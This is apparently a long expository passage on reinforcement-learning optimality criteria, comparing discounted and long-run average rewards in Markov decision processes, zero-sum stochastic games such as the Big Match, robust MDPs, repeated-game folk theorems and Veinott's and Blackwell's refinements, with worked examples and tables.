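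*Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* constructs an example similar to Flynn's, and the doubling-block stream gives a concrete version. Suppose an agent is in a state that gives a reward of 0.51 per step. At any time it can leave for good and receive the doubling-block stream from the beginning. For every γ above 0.99, the Abel mean of that stream is below 0.51. If the agent leaves after k steps, its value is a weighted average of 0.51 and this lower mean, so staying forever is Blackwell optimal.

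If the agent leaves at once, its average reward is above 2/3 at the end of every block of ones. Judged by the upper limit of the average, leaving is better than staying, because leaving gives 2/3 and staying gives 0.51. The n-stage values also keep returning to 2/3 or more, while the discounted value stays at 0.51. The problem therefore has no uniform value, even though a single plan is optimal for every γ near 1.

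The two criteria still disagree if we use the lower limit. Suppose the first state gives a reward of 0.49 instead. For every γ above 0.99, the doubling-block stream has an Abel mean above 0.49, so leaving at once is now Blackwell optimal. But the stream's running average keeps falling back to 1/3, while staying guarantees 0.49. An engineer who trusted the discounted criterion would choose the wrong policy in either case, and moving γ closer to 1 would never reveal the mistake.

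These examples rely on a stream whose average never converges, and the agent's state has to record its position in that stream. *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming* (Flynn, 1976) gives fairly weak conditions under which Blackwell-optimal policies are average-optimal even with countably many states.

### A gap between two linear programs

Shvartsman (2021) turns the training problem into a control problem with continuous costs and a compact set of states. An object starts at rest at position 0. The agent can choose the object's speed only while the object is very close to 0, and after that the speed is fixed. The cost is 1 per step, except between positions 1 and 2, where it is 0 apart from narrow ramps at the edges. Once the object is well past 2, the dynamics keep it within a bounded region, where the cost remains 1.

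At speed 1/n, the object takes about n steps to reach position 1 and another n to reach position 2, so choosing a slow speed is like choosing a long period of training. Because these are costs, the limits are 1 minus the earlier ones, about 1/2 for the n-stage values and 3/4 for the discounted values. Making the ramps and the region of control small enough brings the limits as close to these numbers as we like.

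The n-stage and discounted values in this problem are continuous functions of the starting state, so compactness and continuity alone don't guarantee that the limits agree. The transitions aren't non-expansive, because they can move nearby states farther apart. An object at rest at position 0.5 and another passing it at speed 0.001 start close together but drift apart, and the agent can't prevent it. If the agent could also choose the starting state, both limits would be 0, because it could leave the object at rest between 1 and 2.

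The difference between the limits has a consequence for linear programming, which minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints. To write a long-run cost problem in this form, we use the long-run share of time the agent spends on each state-action pair as the unknowns. The cost is linear in these shares, and the shares must make the agent enter each set of states as often as it leaves.

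These constraints ignore the starting state. To include it, Avrachenkov, Gaitsgory and Gamertsfelder (2022), in *LP Based Upper and Lower Bounds for Cesàro and Abel Limits*, use a second set of unknowns, which we can think of as counting visits on the way to the long-run behaviour. For each state,

visits + long-run share = arrivals from visited states + (1 if it is the starting state, otherwise 0).

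The new van from earlier waits for one step, then moves permanently to the idle route with probability 0.6 or the busy route with probability 0.4. It visits the waiting state only once, so that state's long-run share is 0. The arrivals from that single visit give the correct long-run shares of 0.6 for the idle route and 0.4 for the busy route.

Every linear program has a dual, a maximisation problem whose value can't exceed that of the original minimisation. Here the dual seeks the largest number d for which there are functions ψ and η of the state such that, for every state s and action,

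cost + ψ(s_0) - ψ(s) + expected η(next state) - η(s) ≥ d,

where s_0 is the starting state. The expected value of ψ must also never fall from one step to the next, whatever the agent does. Adding up the inequality over n steps cancels all but the first and last values of η, and the ψ terms can't reduce the total cost. The average cost is therefore at least d minus the spread of η divided by n, and d is a lower bound on the long-run cost.

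Avrachenkov and colleagues prove that the lower and upper limits of both the n-stage and the discounted values lie between the value of the dual and the value of the original program. If those two are equal, both limits exist and agree. A linear program with finitely many unknowns and constraints has the same value as its dual if it has an optimum. But in Shvartsman's problem, the original program must have a value of at least about 3/4 and the dual at most about 1/2, so anyone who solved only one program could be wrong about at least one of the limits.

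Avrachenkov and colleagues also show that if the n-stage values converge in every state to a continuous function of the state, the limit equals the value of the dual. The same is true of the discounted values, so if both limits are continuous, they agree. In Shvartsman's problem, the limits aren't continuous. From position 1.5, the long-run cost is 0 if the object is at rest and 1 if it has any positive speed, however small.

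### Letting the discount vanish

With infinitely many states, researchers often find an average-optimal policy by solving discounted problems and letting γ approach 1. This is the vanishing-discount method, and its literature usually works with costs. Let m_γ be the lowest expected discounted total cost from any starting state, and let u_γ(s) be the extra cost of starting in s. The standard equation for the best discounted cost then becomes

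For each state s, (1 - γ)m_γ + u_γ(s) equals the minimum over all actions of the cost plus γ times the expected value of u_γ at the next state.

Suppose that as γ approaches 1, we obtain a number w, a non-negative function u and a policy for which

cost + expected u(next state) ≤ w + u(s)

in every state. Adding this up over n steps shows that the policy's expected total cost is at most nw + u(s), because u is never negative. Its average cost is therefore at most w. If w is the upper limit of (1 - γ)m_γ, no policy can do better. Every policy's discounted total is at least m_γ, and the upper limit of its average cost is at least that of its Abel mean.

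The method can succeed even when convergence isn't uniform over states. Suppose an agent in state k > 0 moves to k - 1 at each step, at a cost of 1, and stays in state 0 at no cost. Then m_γ is 0 and u_γ(k) = 1 + γ + ... + γ^(k-1), which is at most k for every γ. In the limit, w = 0 and u(k) = k, and the inequality holds. The average cost over n steps tends to 0 from every state, but not uniformly, because it is still 1 from any state k ≥ n.

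In 1993 Manfred Schäl gave general conditions for the method to work. Some policy must have a finite average cost from some state, and u_γ(s) must stay bounded as γ approaches 1, separately for each s. He also assumed enough continuity and compactness for minimising actions to exist and still minimise in the limit. The training problem fails the condition on u_γ if we treat 1 minus the reward as a cost. An agent that has already retired has a total cost of 1/(1 - γ), while one with enough rewards of 1 ahead of it has a total cost near zero, so the extra cost of being retired grows without bound as γ approaches 1.

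In 2012, Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zadoianchuk weakened the bound on u_γ(s), requiring only that u_γ(s) not tend to infinity. It then needs to stay bounded only along some sequence of discount factors, which can depend on s. In *Average-Cost MDPs with Infinite State and Action Sets*, Feinberg, Kasyanov and Paliichuk (2024) study a condition between the original bound and the 2012 requirement. They fix one sequence of discount factors approaching 1 and require that, for each s, u_γ(s) not tend to infinity along it.

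Under this condition and suitable continuity assumptions, some optimal policy chooses each action using only the current state. Its average cost is the same from every state and equals the upper limit of (1 - γ)m_γ. If (1 - γ)m_γ also approaches its lower limit along the chosen sequence, the two limits are equal, so (1 - γ)m_γ, the best normalised discounted cost from the most favourable state, converges to the best average cost.

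Feinberg and colleagues also give conditions under which the inequality becomes an equation when the policy takes the best action in each state. One set requires that u_γ(s) converge in every state along the sequence, that it not drop suddenly between nearby states, and that large values at unlikely next states not distort the expectation. Cavazos-Cadena showed in 1991 that, with a countable set of states, the inequality can hold while the equation fails. The inequality is still enough to identify an optimal policy.

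## What changes when an opponent also chooses?

An agent facing an opponent may have to remember the opponent's past choices to do well in the long run, even in a game with only three states. If the game has finitely many states and actions, the n-stage and discounted values still converge to the same limit. If the players choose from a continuum of actions, or can't see the state, both values may oscillate instead of converging.

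### The Shapley operator

In a zero-sum stochastic game, two players see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. The state and the two actions determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Player 1 receives the reward and wants it to be high, while player 2 wants it to be low. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953. A Markov decision process is the special case in which player 2 has only one action.

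A strategy can use the whole history and choose actions at random. Randomness may be essential. If player 1 has to guess which hand player 2 has hidden a coin in, a predictable guess may lose every time, but a random one wins half the time.

The n-stage value V_n(s) is now the highest expected average over n steps that player 1 can guarantee from state s, whatever player 2 does. The discounted value V_γ(s) uses the Abel mean instead. With finitely many states and actions, player 2 can keep player 1's expected average from exceeding these values.

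Shapley's method reduces a long game to a series of one-step games. Let f list a number for each state, standing for what player 1 can expect from the rest of the game. The Shapley operator Ψ turns f into a new list. Its entry for s is the value of a one-step game in which player 1's payoff is the reward plus the expected f of the next state. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, uses it to write both values:

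n V_n = Ψ((n - 1) V_(n-1)) and V_γ = (1 - γ) Ψ(γ V_γ/(1 - γ)).

The first equation gives the n-stage values in turn, starting from V_0 = 0. The second has exactly one solution for each γ. To play optimally over n steps, the players need to know only the state and the number of steps left, and with discounting they need only the state.

For example, suppose player 1 is hiding and player 2 has a single snowball. At each step, player 1 hides or runs, while player 2 holds the snowball or throws it. Player 1 escapes by running during a hold or hiding during a throw, and earns 1 at that step and every later one. If player 1 runs during a throw, the reward is 0 at that step and every later one. If player 1 hides and player 2 holds, the reward is 0 and they play again. Renault solves a game with these payoffs. If V is the game's discounted value, the one-step game is as follows.

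| | Hold | Throw |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | γV | 1 |
| Run | 1 | 0 |

Player 1 should run with the probability that makes the expected payoff the same in both columns, which gives V = 1/(2 - γV). The solution is V = 1/(1 + √(1 - γ)), and the probability of running is 1 - V. The value is about 0.909 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.990 at γ = 0.9999.

The limit is 1, but convergence is slow because the distance from the limit shrinks only like √(1 - γ). In a finite decision process with one agent, the best discounted value is a ratio of polynomials in γ once γ is close enough to 1, so its distance from the limit shrinks at least in proportion to 1 - γ.

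### The Big Match

Dean Gillette described the Big Match in 1957. At each step player 1 decides whether to stop or go on, and player 2 chooses left or right.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 now and forever | 0 now and forever |
| Go on | 0, then play again | 1, then play again |

Player 1 is trying to guess player 2's choice, and stopping is a bet on left that fixes the reward for good.

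Every n-stage value and every discounted value is 1/2. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin at every step to choose left or right. With n steps left, player 1 can guarantee 1/2 by stopping with probability 1/(n + 1). If player 2 chooses left, the expected total is then n/(n + 1) from stopping plus n/(n + 1) times (n - 1)/2 from going on, which adds up to n/2. Choosing right gives the same total. With discounting, player 1 should stop with probability (1 - γ)/(2 - γ) at every step.

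None of these strategies works if player 1 doesn't know how long the game will last. Suppose player 1 stops with the same positive probability at every step. If player 2 always chooses right, player 1 will eventually stop and get 0 forever. At γ = 0.99, the optimal discounted strategy stops after 100 steps on average, so its average reward over 10,000 steps is at most about 0.01. If player 1 never stops, player 2 can choose left at every step, and the average is again 0.

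Varying the probability of stopping according to a timetable doesn't help player 1. If player 1 is sure to stop eventually, player 2 can choose right at every step. Otherwise, player 2 can choose right until player 1 is very unlikely to stop at any later step, and then choose left forever. Either way, the long-run average is close to 0.

In 1968 David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a strategy for player 1 that uses player 2's past choices. Let m be the number of times player 2 has chosen right minus the number of times they have chosen left, and fix a whole number M. At each step, player 1 stops with probability 1/(m + M + 1)^2. After many rights, player 1 has earned a lot and rarely stops. Player 1 has earned little after many lefts, but is more likely to stop, which would benefit player 1 if player 2 chose left again.

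Renault proves that the expected average over n steps is at least

M/(2(M + 1)) - M/(2n),

whatever player 2 does.

| Steps | Guarantee with M = 9 | Guarantee with M = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.405 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.446 | 0.446 |
| 10,000 | 0.450 | 0.490 |
| 100,000 | 0.450 | 0.495 |

The proof gives player 1 a score of 1/2 while the game is going on, 1 after stopping on left, and 0 after stopping on right. Let b(M) = M/(2(M + 1)) be the lowest expected score we want to guarantee. If player 2 chooses right, player 1 stops with probability 1/(M + 1)^2 and scores 0. Otherwise play continues as if M were one larger, so the expected score is at least

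(1 - 1/(M + 1)^2) b(M + 1) = b(M).

If player 2 chooses left, stopping scores 1 and continuing reduces M by one, and the result is again exactly b(M). The same argument applies at every step, so the expected score never falls below b(M).

We still have to replace the score of 1/2 with the rewards player 1 actually receives before stopping. The strategy is certain to stop if lefts ever outnumber rights by M. Until then, player 1's total reward falls short of half the number of steps by at most M/2. Dividing this shortfall by n gives the last term of the bound.

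### Finite games always have a limit

In 1976 Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved that in every game with finitely many states and actions, V_γ and V_n converge to the same limit. The conditions for V_γ to be the value are a finite list of polynomial inequalities in γ, the values and the players' probabilities. A theorem of algebra then implies that when γ is close to 1, V_γ is a power series in (1 - γ)^(1/M) for some whole number M (2 in the snowball game). A bounded series of this kind can't oscillate forever, so V_γ converges.

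To show that V_n has the same limit, Renault gives a proof that he believes is due to Abraham Neyman. Let W_n be the discounted value at γ = 1 - 1/n. Applying Ψ to two lists never increases the largest difference between them, and from this it follows that V_n differs from W_n by at most

(1/n)(|W_2 - W_1| + 2|W_3 - W_2| + ... + (n - 1)|W_n - W_(n-1)|),

where |...| is the largest difference over all states. The power series implies that the changes in W add up to a finite total. The bound therefore goes to 0, because the early changes have little weight and the late ones have a small sum.

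The n-stage values can behave less regularly than the discounted ones. Bewley and Kohlberg gave an example in which V_n shrinks like (ln n)/n, which no series in fractional powers of 1/n can match.

Jean-François Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that every finite game also has a uniform value, meaning that each player has a strategy that is nearly optimal for every sufficiently long horizon and for every γ close enough to 1. Their strategy generalises the one for the Big Match. Player 1 keeps an imaginary discount factor and at each step plays the optimal stationary strategy for it. Player 1 raises the factor, becoming more patient, after a reward that is high compared with the value of the next state, and lowers it after a low one, though never below its starting level. Player 1 doesn't need to know the real horizon or discount factor, but does need to see the state and the rewards.

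A player who faces an opponent may need to remember past play, whereas a single agent in a finite decision process always has a stationary policy that maximises the long-run average. In the Big Match, player 1 can guarantee only 0 with a stationary strategy, although the uniform value is 1/2.

### Tauberian theorems for games

*A Tauberian theorem for nonexpansive operators and applications to zero-sum stochastic games* (Ziliotto, 2018) extends Lehrer and Sorin's uniform theorem to two players. V_n converges uniformly over starting states if and only if V_γ does, and the limits are then equal. The sets of states and actions can be infinite, but rewards must be bounded, and values must exist and satisfy Shapley's equations.

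The one-agent proof can't be repeated directly because it uses the fact that V_γ is never above the mixture of n-stage values with weights w_n. With an opponent, V_γ can be higher than the mixture, since the opponent may need different strategies to hold the average down at different horizons.

Ziliotto works with the operator instead of individual streams. If V_n converges uniformly, we can compare the n-stage game with the discounted game at γ = 1 - 1/n over their first εn steps. The weights in the two games differ over these steps by a total of about ε^2/2. Afterwards, the discounted game has about 1 - ε of its weight left, and the n-stage game has (1 - ε)n steps left, with a value close to V_n because of uniform convergence. If D is the largest difference between V_γ and V_n over all states, then D is at most about (1 - ε)D plus a multiple of ε^2. So D is at most about a multiple of ε,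 and we can make ε as small as we like.

Khlopin has two theorems of this kind. *On Uniform Tauberian Theorems for Dynamic Games* (Khlopin, 2018) assumes that each game has a value both players can enforce, and that a player can switch strategies at a time fixed in advance. *Tauberian theorem for value functions* (Khlopin, 2018) drops both conditions and assumes only the dynamic programming principle, under which replacing the rest of a game after h steps with its value doesn't change the value of the whole game. This covers games in which player 1 has to reveal a strategy first and player 2 can exploit it. Both theorems still require uniform convergence.

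For one agent, uniform convergence of V_n doesn't guarantee that a single plan works for every long horizon. It does guarantee this in a recursive game, where the reward is 0 until the players reach a state that they can never leave and that has a constant reward. The snowball game is recursive, but the Big Match isn't. *Recursive games* (Li and Venel, 2015) proves that a recursive game with countably many states and finitely many actions in each has a uniform value whenever its n-stage values converge uniformly.

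### Simple games whose values never settle

The Tauberian theorems do not guarantee that the values converge. Vigeral (2013), in *A Zero-Sum Stochastic Game with Compact Action Sets and no Asymptotic Value*, constructs a game with four states in which neither V_n nor V_γ converges. The actions are numbers from an interval, the rewards depend only on the state, and the transition probabilities are continuous functions of the actions.

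The construction starts from a finite game. A plus state has reward 1 and a minus state has reward -1, and each player can stay or quit. If both stay, the state doesn't change, and if exactly one quits, they move to the other state. If both quit in the plus state, the reward becomes 1 forever with probability p. If both quit in the minus state, it becomes -1 forever with probability q. Otherwise they remain where they are. The discounted value from either state tends to

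(√p - √q)/(√p + √q),

which is 1/3 if p = 4q and -1/3 if q = 4p.

As γ approaches 1, both players quit with smaller and smaller probabilities, roughly in proportion to √(1 - γ). In a finite game, p and q are constants. Vigeral lets the players choose numbers that act like the quitting probabilities, and makes the ratio of p to q depend on those numbers. The ratio swings slowly between two positive bounds as the numbers approach 0. More patient players choose smaller numbers, so neither the ratio nor the value converges. In one version of the game, according to Vigeral, player 1 can guarantee an average of 1 over 10^(2k) steps, while player 2 can hold the average to -1 over 10^(2k+1) steps.

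Even with finitely many actions, the values may not converge if the players can't see the state. *Zero-sum repeated games* (Ziliotto, 2013) gives an example with seven states and two actions, continue and quit. Each state has one player who controls it. Both players see every action and reward and receive the same signals, but they can't always tell which state they are in. The discounted value has no limit as γ approaches 1. In a variation of the game, V_n has no limit either.

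Both players always have the same belief about the state, so we can treat this belief as the state of a new game, which both players can see. The new game has infinitely many states, so Bewley and Kohlberg's theorem no longer applies. Each player in effect chooses how many favourable signals to wait for before quitting. Player 1 can choose any whole number, but player 2 can choose only an even one. Roughly speaking, the ideal number of signals grows as γ approaches 1, and player 2 is at a disadvantage whenever that number is close to an odd number.

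The game disproves two conjectures that Mertens made in the 1980s. He expected V_n and V_γ to have a common limit in every game with finitely many states, actions and signals. He also expected that a player who knows at least as much as the opponent could guarantee this limit in all long games.

The later paper by Ziliotto describes another game with a hidden state, in which, from one starting state, V_n and V_γ converge to different limits. If the values in such a game converged from every starting belief, they would converge uniformly, and the two limits would agree. So there must be other starting beliefs from which the values don't converge.

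### When nature is the opponent

An engineer may know only a range for each transition probability. A robust decision process treats this uncertainty as an opponent, usually called nature, who picks the probabilities from a given set to minimize the agent's average. In the standard model, nature picks them once and keeps them forever, unlike player 2, who can change actions at every step.

*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Velasquez and colleagues, 2023) considers only stationary policies and assumes that every policy, combined with any choice by nature, produces a unichain Markov chain. The worst-case discounted value then converges to the worst-case average. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) allows any policy and any chain structure, and finds that the answer depends on how nature's choices for different actions are connected.

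In an sa-rectangular set, nature picks the probabilities separately for each state and action. The process is like a game in which the agent moves first and nature responds, so the agent gains nothing by randomising. For example, if a van can take one of two roads, nature can slow whichever road the van takes. If the set is also compact, some deterministic stationary policy maximises the worst-case average. The same policy is optimal whether we use the lower or the upper limit of the average, and whether we take the expectation before or after the limit. It remains optimal even if nature can change its choice over time.

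Nature may have no worst choice, though. In an example by Grand-Clément and colleagues, the agent has only one action and starts in a state with reward 0. Nature picks α between 0 and 1. With probability α(1 - α) the agent moves to a state where its reward is -1 forever, and with probability α^2 to one where its reward is 0 forever. Otherwise it stays. For any positive α, the long-run average is -(1 - α), which approaches -1 as α shrinks. At α = 0 the agent never leaves, so the average is 0, the highest possible. Yet the worst α for a discounted agent tends to 0 as γ approaches 1.

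A Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist either. If the sets for two actions have curved boundaries that cross infinitely often, the better action can keep changing as γ approaches 1. This doesn't happen with the sets engineers normally use, such as all probabilities within a given distance of an estimate.

In an s-rectangular set, nature makes one choice in each state that covers all the actions there. For the van, this could be the weather, which affects both roads and doesn't depend on which one the van takes. The agent and nature now choose simultaneously, and randomising can help.

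The Big Match becomes such a process if nature must choose right with the same probability q at every step. Every stationary policy still guarantees only 0. But the agent can toss a coin at the first step, stopping immediately on heads and never stopping on tails. Stopping gives an average of 1 - q and never stopping gives q, so the expected average is 1/2 whatever q is. Nature can prevent anything better by setting q to 1/2. The optimal policy therefore has to change over time, although it doesn't have to depend on nature's past choices. If nature could change q between steps, it would choose right at the first step and left from then on, and this policy would get 0.

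Other s-rectangular sets have no optimal policy. A simple example is the snowball game when nature must hold the snowball with the same probability at every step. The agent can guarantee an average of at least 1 - ε by running with probability ε at every step. It can't guarantee 1, because a policy that might run could do so just as nature throws, and a policy that never runs gets 0 if nature never throws.

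For sa-rectangular sets, Wang and Atia extend the theory to multichain processes, in which the best gain can depend on the starting state. A single stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. For any δ > 0, there is also a single horizon beyond which this policy's expected average reward from each state is at least that state's best gain minus δ, whatever nature does.

The gain g and the bias h satisfy two equations, in which both players put gain before bias. With t steps left, the rest of the process is worth about tg + h, so for large t a difference in gain outweighs any difference in bias. Nature therefore first minimises the expected gain of the next state, and the agent picks the actions for which this minimum is highest. They consider the reward plus the expected bias only among the choices that tie. In the first equation, g equals this highest minimum. Any constant g satisfies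 that equation, so finding the gain also takes the second, in which g + h equals the best reward plus expected bias among the tied choices.

Every finite solution gives the correct gain, but a finite solution may not exist. In the example with α, the worst-case gain from the starting state is -1, and only α = 0 preserves it. The agent then stays and earns 0, so the second equation becomes -1 + h = 0 + h, which is impossible. Wang and Atia show that a solution always exists if nature's sets are polytopes, which have finitely many corners.

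### Patient players in repeated games

In a repeated game, the players face the same choices at every step, and their interests may partly coincide. Suppose two firms each set a high or a low price. They earn 3 each if both choose high and 1 each if both choose low. If only one chooses low, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. In a single round, each firm does best by choosing low.

Folk theorems describe what the firms can sustain if they play forever. A set of average payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if some mixture of the possible outcomes produces it. If feasible payoffs give each player more than the others can force it down to, some equilibrium produces them as long-run averages. In the 1970s Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Ariel Rubinstein, proved this for infinitely patient players, even when the equilibrium must never give any player a reason to abandon the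 plan, including while punishing someone.

If players care only about their long-run average, a single punishment of any finite length does not lower their payoff. The firms could agree to charge high prices and to follow any undercutting with two rounds of low prices. A firm that undercuts at every opportunity then earns 4, 1, 1 repeatedly, which averages 2 per round instead of the 3 it would earn by keeping to the agreement.

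A deviation may also produce a stream whose average has no limit, and then the choice between the upper and lower limit matters. Suppose a player would get 1/2 per step by following the plan and the doubling-block stream by deviating. The deviation is worth 2/3 by the upper limit and 1/3 by the lower, so the plan is an equilibrium only under the lower limit. The firms' agreement is an equilibrium even under the upper limit. Each time a deviating firm earns 4, it then earns at most 1 in each of two rounds, so the upper limit of its average can't exceed 3.

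Rubinstein compared streams directly, counting one as better than another if the lower limit of the average difference between them is positive. By this criterion, as by the lower limit, the deviation in the example is not an improvement. But unlike comparing the ranges of the two averages, this criterion also counts adding 0.1 to every reward in the doubling-block stream as an improvement.

The choice of limit also affects which payoffs are possible. If two players divide 1 at every step, their average payoffs should add up to 1. But if one receives the doubling-block stream and the other receives the rest, neither their lower limits nor their upper limits add up to 1, as with the two vans earlier. We can avoid this by allowing only plans whose averages converge, or by using a Banach limit.

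## What does a long-run average ignore, and can finer criteria restore it?

The long-run average ignores whatever happens in any finite number of steps. Two policies can tie even if one loses heavily at the start, and an agent that can always gain by waiting may wait forever. Finer criteria can break ties by comparing total rewards and then their timing. At least one policy satisfies the finest criterion, Blackwell optimality, whenever there are finitely many states and actions, though finding that policy by discounting may require a discount factor γ extremely close to 1.

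### A million lost steps

Suppose an agent loses 1 at each of its first million steps and then earns 1 per step. For n over a million, its average reward over the first n steps is 1 - 2,000,000/n. This is 0 after two million steps and 0.99 after 200 million, and the limit is 1. An agent that earns 1 per step from the start also has a long-run average of 1, so the two policies tie. The Abel mean of the first policy is 2γ^1,000,000 - 1, which also approaches 1 as γ approaches 1.

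If all rewards are between 0 and 1, replacing the first m of them changes C_n by at most m/n, which goes to 0 as n grows for any fixed m. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* describes the average as a measure of steady-state behaviour that ignores any reward gathered in finite time.

Even infinitely many bad steps can leave the long-run average unchanged if they become rare enough. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step except the perfect squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), where it earns 0. Over n steps it misses about √n rewards. The total loss grows without bound, but the average loss is about 1/√n, which tends to 0, so the long-run average is still 1.

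### An agent that never starts

Hutter remarks that "immortal agents are lazy", and a small change to his example shows the problem in the long-run average. An agent earns nothing until it switches to a new activity, which it can do only once. If it switches at step k, it earns (k - 1)/k at every step from k onward.

Switching at step k gives a long-run average of 1 - 1/k. Waiting one more step always improves this, because the steps spent waiting earn no reward but don't affect the limit, and the later reward is slightly higher. The average can get arbitrarily close to 1, but no policy reaches it. An agent that waits whenever waiting is better never switches, so its average is 0, the worst possible.

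The agent could settle for a nearly optimal policy, since switching at step 100 or later comes within 0.01 of the best value. But the criterion still ranks a switch at step one billion above a switch at step 100, even though the later switch means almost a billion more steps without reward for a gain of about 0.01 per step.

In Hutter's original version, the agent receives (k - 1)/k only once, so every policy has a long-run average of 0. An agent that maximises its total reward over m steps should switch at the last possible moment. That moment gets later without bound as m grows, so in the limit the agent never switches. An agent that looks only one step ahead never switches either, because at every step it plans to switch at the next one.

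A best policy exists again for any fixed γ below 1. In the modified version, switching at step k gives an Abel mean of γ^k (k - 1)/k. Waiting one more step multiplies this mean by γk^2/(k^2 - 1), which is greater than 1 exactly when k is less than 1/√(1 - γ).

| γ | Best step at which to switch | Abel mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.492 |
| 0.99 | 10 or 11 | 0.814 |
| 0.9999 | 100 or 101 | 0.980 |
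| 0.999999 | 1,000 or 1,001 | 0.998 |

The agent also keeps to its plan. After it has waited j steps, the values of all the remaining choices have grown by the same factor, 1/γ^j, so the best k does not change. Hutter's one-off reward has a discounted total of γ^k (k - 1)/k, so the same k is best there too.

The best switching time k still goes to infinity as γ approaches 1, so someone has to choose a particular γ, and Hutter asks how. A finer criterion doesn't help with the modified problem, because finer criteria break ties between policies with equal averages, and no two switching times here have the same average.

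### Comparing running totals

The million lost steps leave the long-run averages tied, and the obvious way to break the tie is to compare totals. Let D_n be the first stream's total after n steps minus the second's. The first stream overtakes the second if the lower limit of D_n is positive, that is, if from some step onwards it stays ahead by at least some fixed positive amount. The agent that starts its routine at once is ahead by 2 million at every step after the first million, so its stream overtakes the other.

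Overtaking often fails to rank streams that cycle. A van that starts at the depot earns 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., and one that starts at a customer's door earns 0, 1, 0, 1, .... The first van's cumulative lead, D_n, is 1, 0, 1, 0, .... It returns to zero at every second step, so neither stream overtakes the other.

We could weaken the rule and count the first stream as at least as good whenever the lower limit of D_n is 0 or more. That would rank the van at the depot higher. But even the weaker rule can't rank the van's stream against a steady reward of 1/2 per step plus a bonus of 0.2 at the first step, because D_n then alternates between 0.3 and -0.2.

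Average overtaking applies Cesàro averaging to the lead D_n. It ranks the first stream higher if the lower limit of (D_1 + ... + D_n)/n is positive. Arthur Veinott introduced the criterion in 1966, and Eric Denardo and Bruce Miller developed it in 1968. The van at the depot has an average lead of 1/2 over the van at the door and 0.05 over the steady reward with the bonus.

The first van leads by 1/2 because the second van's stream is the same stream delayed by one step, with a 0 put in front. Delaying any stream this way lowers its total after n steps by r_(n-1), the original stream's latest reward, which the delayed stream has not yet received. The original stream's average lead is therefore the Cesàro average of its rewards, so under average overtaking, a one-step delay lowers a stream's value by one step's average reward.

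Discounting leads to the same comparison. If d_t is the difference between the two rewards at step t, then d_t = D_(t+1) - D_t, and

d_0 + γ d_1 + γ^2 d_2 + ... = (1 - γ)(D_1 + γ D_2 + γ^2 D_3 + ...).

The right-hand side is the Abel mean of the leads. If the leads are bounded, Hardy and Littlewood's theorem implies that this mean converges as γ approaches 1 exactly when their Cesàro mean converges, and to the same limit. For the two vans, the Abel mean is 1/(1 + γ), which approaches 1/2. We can therefore find the average lead by subtracting one discounted total from the other, without the factor 1 - γ, and letting γ approach 1.

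### Bias and the levels beyond it

For two stationary policies with the same gain in a finite process, the average lead is the difference between their biases. A policy is bias optimal if, from every state, it has the highest gain and also the highest bias among the policies with that gain. Bias optimality rules out a needless million-step loss because the loss lowers the bias by 2 million.

Biases can tie as well. Suppose one job pays 1 only at the first step, and another pays 1 only at the second. Both have a gain of 0 and a bias of 1, though most people would take the earlier payment.

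Veinott's 1969 criteria deal with all such ties in order. To test a policy at level d, we subtract another policy's discounted total from its own, divide by (1 - γ)^d, and let γ approach 1. The policy is optimal at that level if the lower limit is nonnegative for every competing policy and starting state. At d = -1, we multiply the difference by 1 - γ, which gives the ordinary comparison of averages, and level 0 is bias optimality.

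| Better stream | Worse stream | Difference in discounted totals | Level that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, ... | 1, 1, 1, 1, ... | 1/(1 - γ) | -1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, ... | 0, 0, 0, 0, ... | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, ... | 0, 1, 0, 0, ... | 1 - γ | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, ... | 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, ... | (1 - γ)^2 | 2 |

In the last row, both streams give a total reward of 2, and their rewards arrive at step 1 on average. The first stream is slightly better because each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by less than the previous step did. Moving one reward a step earlier therefore gains more than moving the other a step later loses.

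Each level only breaks ties left by the previous levels. According to Dewanto and Gallagher, Veinott showed that in a process with finitely many states, a policy that is optimal at the level equal to the number of states is also optimal at every later level and is Blackwell optimal.

### Optimal for every γ close to 1

Blackwell proved in 1962 that every process with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell-optimal policy, which is one that is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* outlines a proof that uses little more than polynomial algebra.

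Each entry of the inverse of I - γP is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so a stationary policy's discounted total from any state is one too. The difference between two policies' totals from the same state is also such a ratio, so it is zero either for every γ or for only finitely many.

There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and for any discount factor γ below 1, at least one of them is optimal from every state. Compare the discounted totals of every pair of these policies from each starting state, and let γ* be the largest discount factor below 1 at which any two totals cross, leaving out pairs that are equal at every γ. No comparison changes sign above γ*, so a policy that is optimal at one discount factor between γ* and 1 is optimal at all of them.

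The late-switch problem has no Blackwell-optimal policy. The existence proof fails here because it needs a last discount factor below 1 at which the discounted totals of two policies cross. For every k from 2 upwards, the totals for switching at k and at k + 1 cross at γ = 1 - 1/k^2, so the crossings come arbitrarily close to 1 and there is no last one. With infinitely many states, a Blackwell-optimal policy can also fail to maximise the average, as in Flynn's counterexample.

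### How close to 1 does γ have to be?

Suppose an agent can earn 1 per step from now on, or earn nothing for 100 steps and then 2 per step forever. The second option has twice the long-run average. With discount factor γ, the Abel means are 1 and 2γ^100, so a discounted agent takes the second option only if γ is above 2^(-1/100), or about 0.9931. At γ = 0.99, the second option's Abel mean is about 0.73, so the agent turns it down.

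A longer wait raises the threshold, and so does a smaller improvement.

| Empty steps | Reward per step afterwards | γ must exceed | 1/(1 - γ) must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.99309 | 145 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.99931 | 1,443 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.99905 | 1,050 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.99990 | 10,050 |

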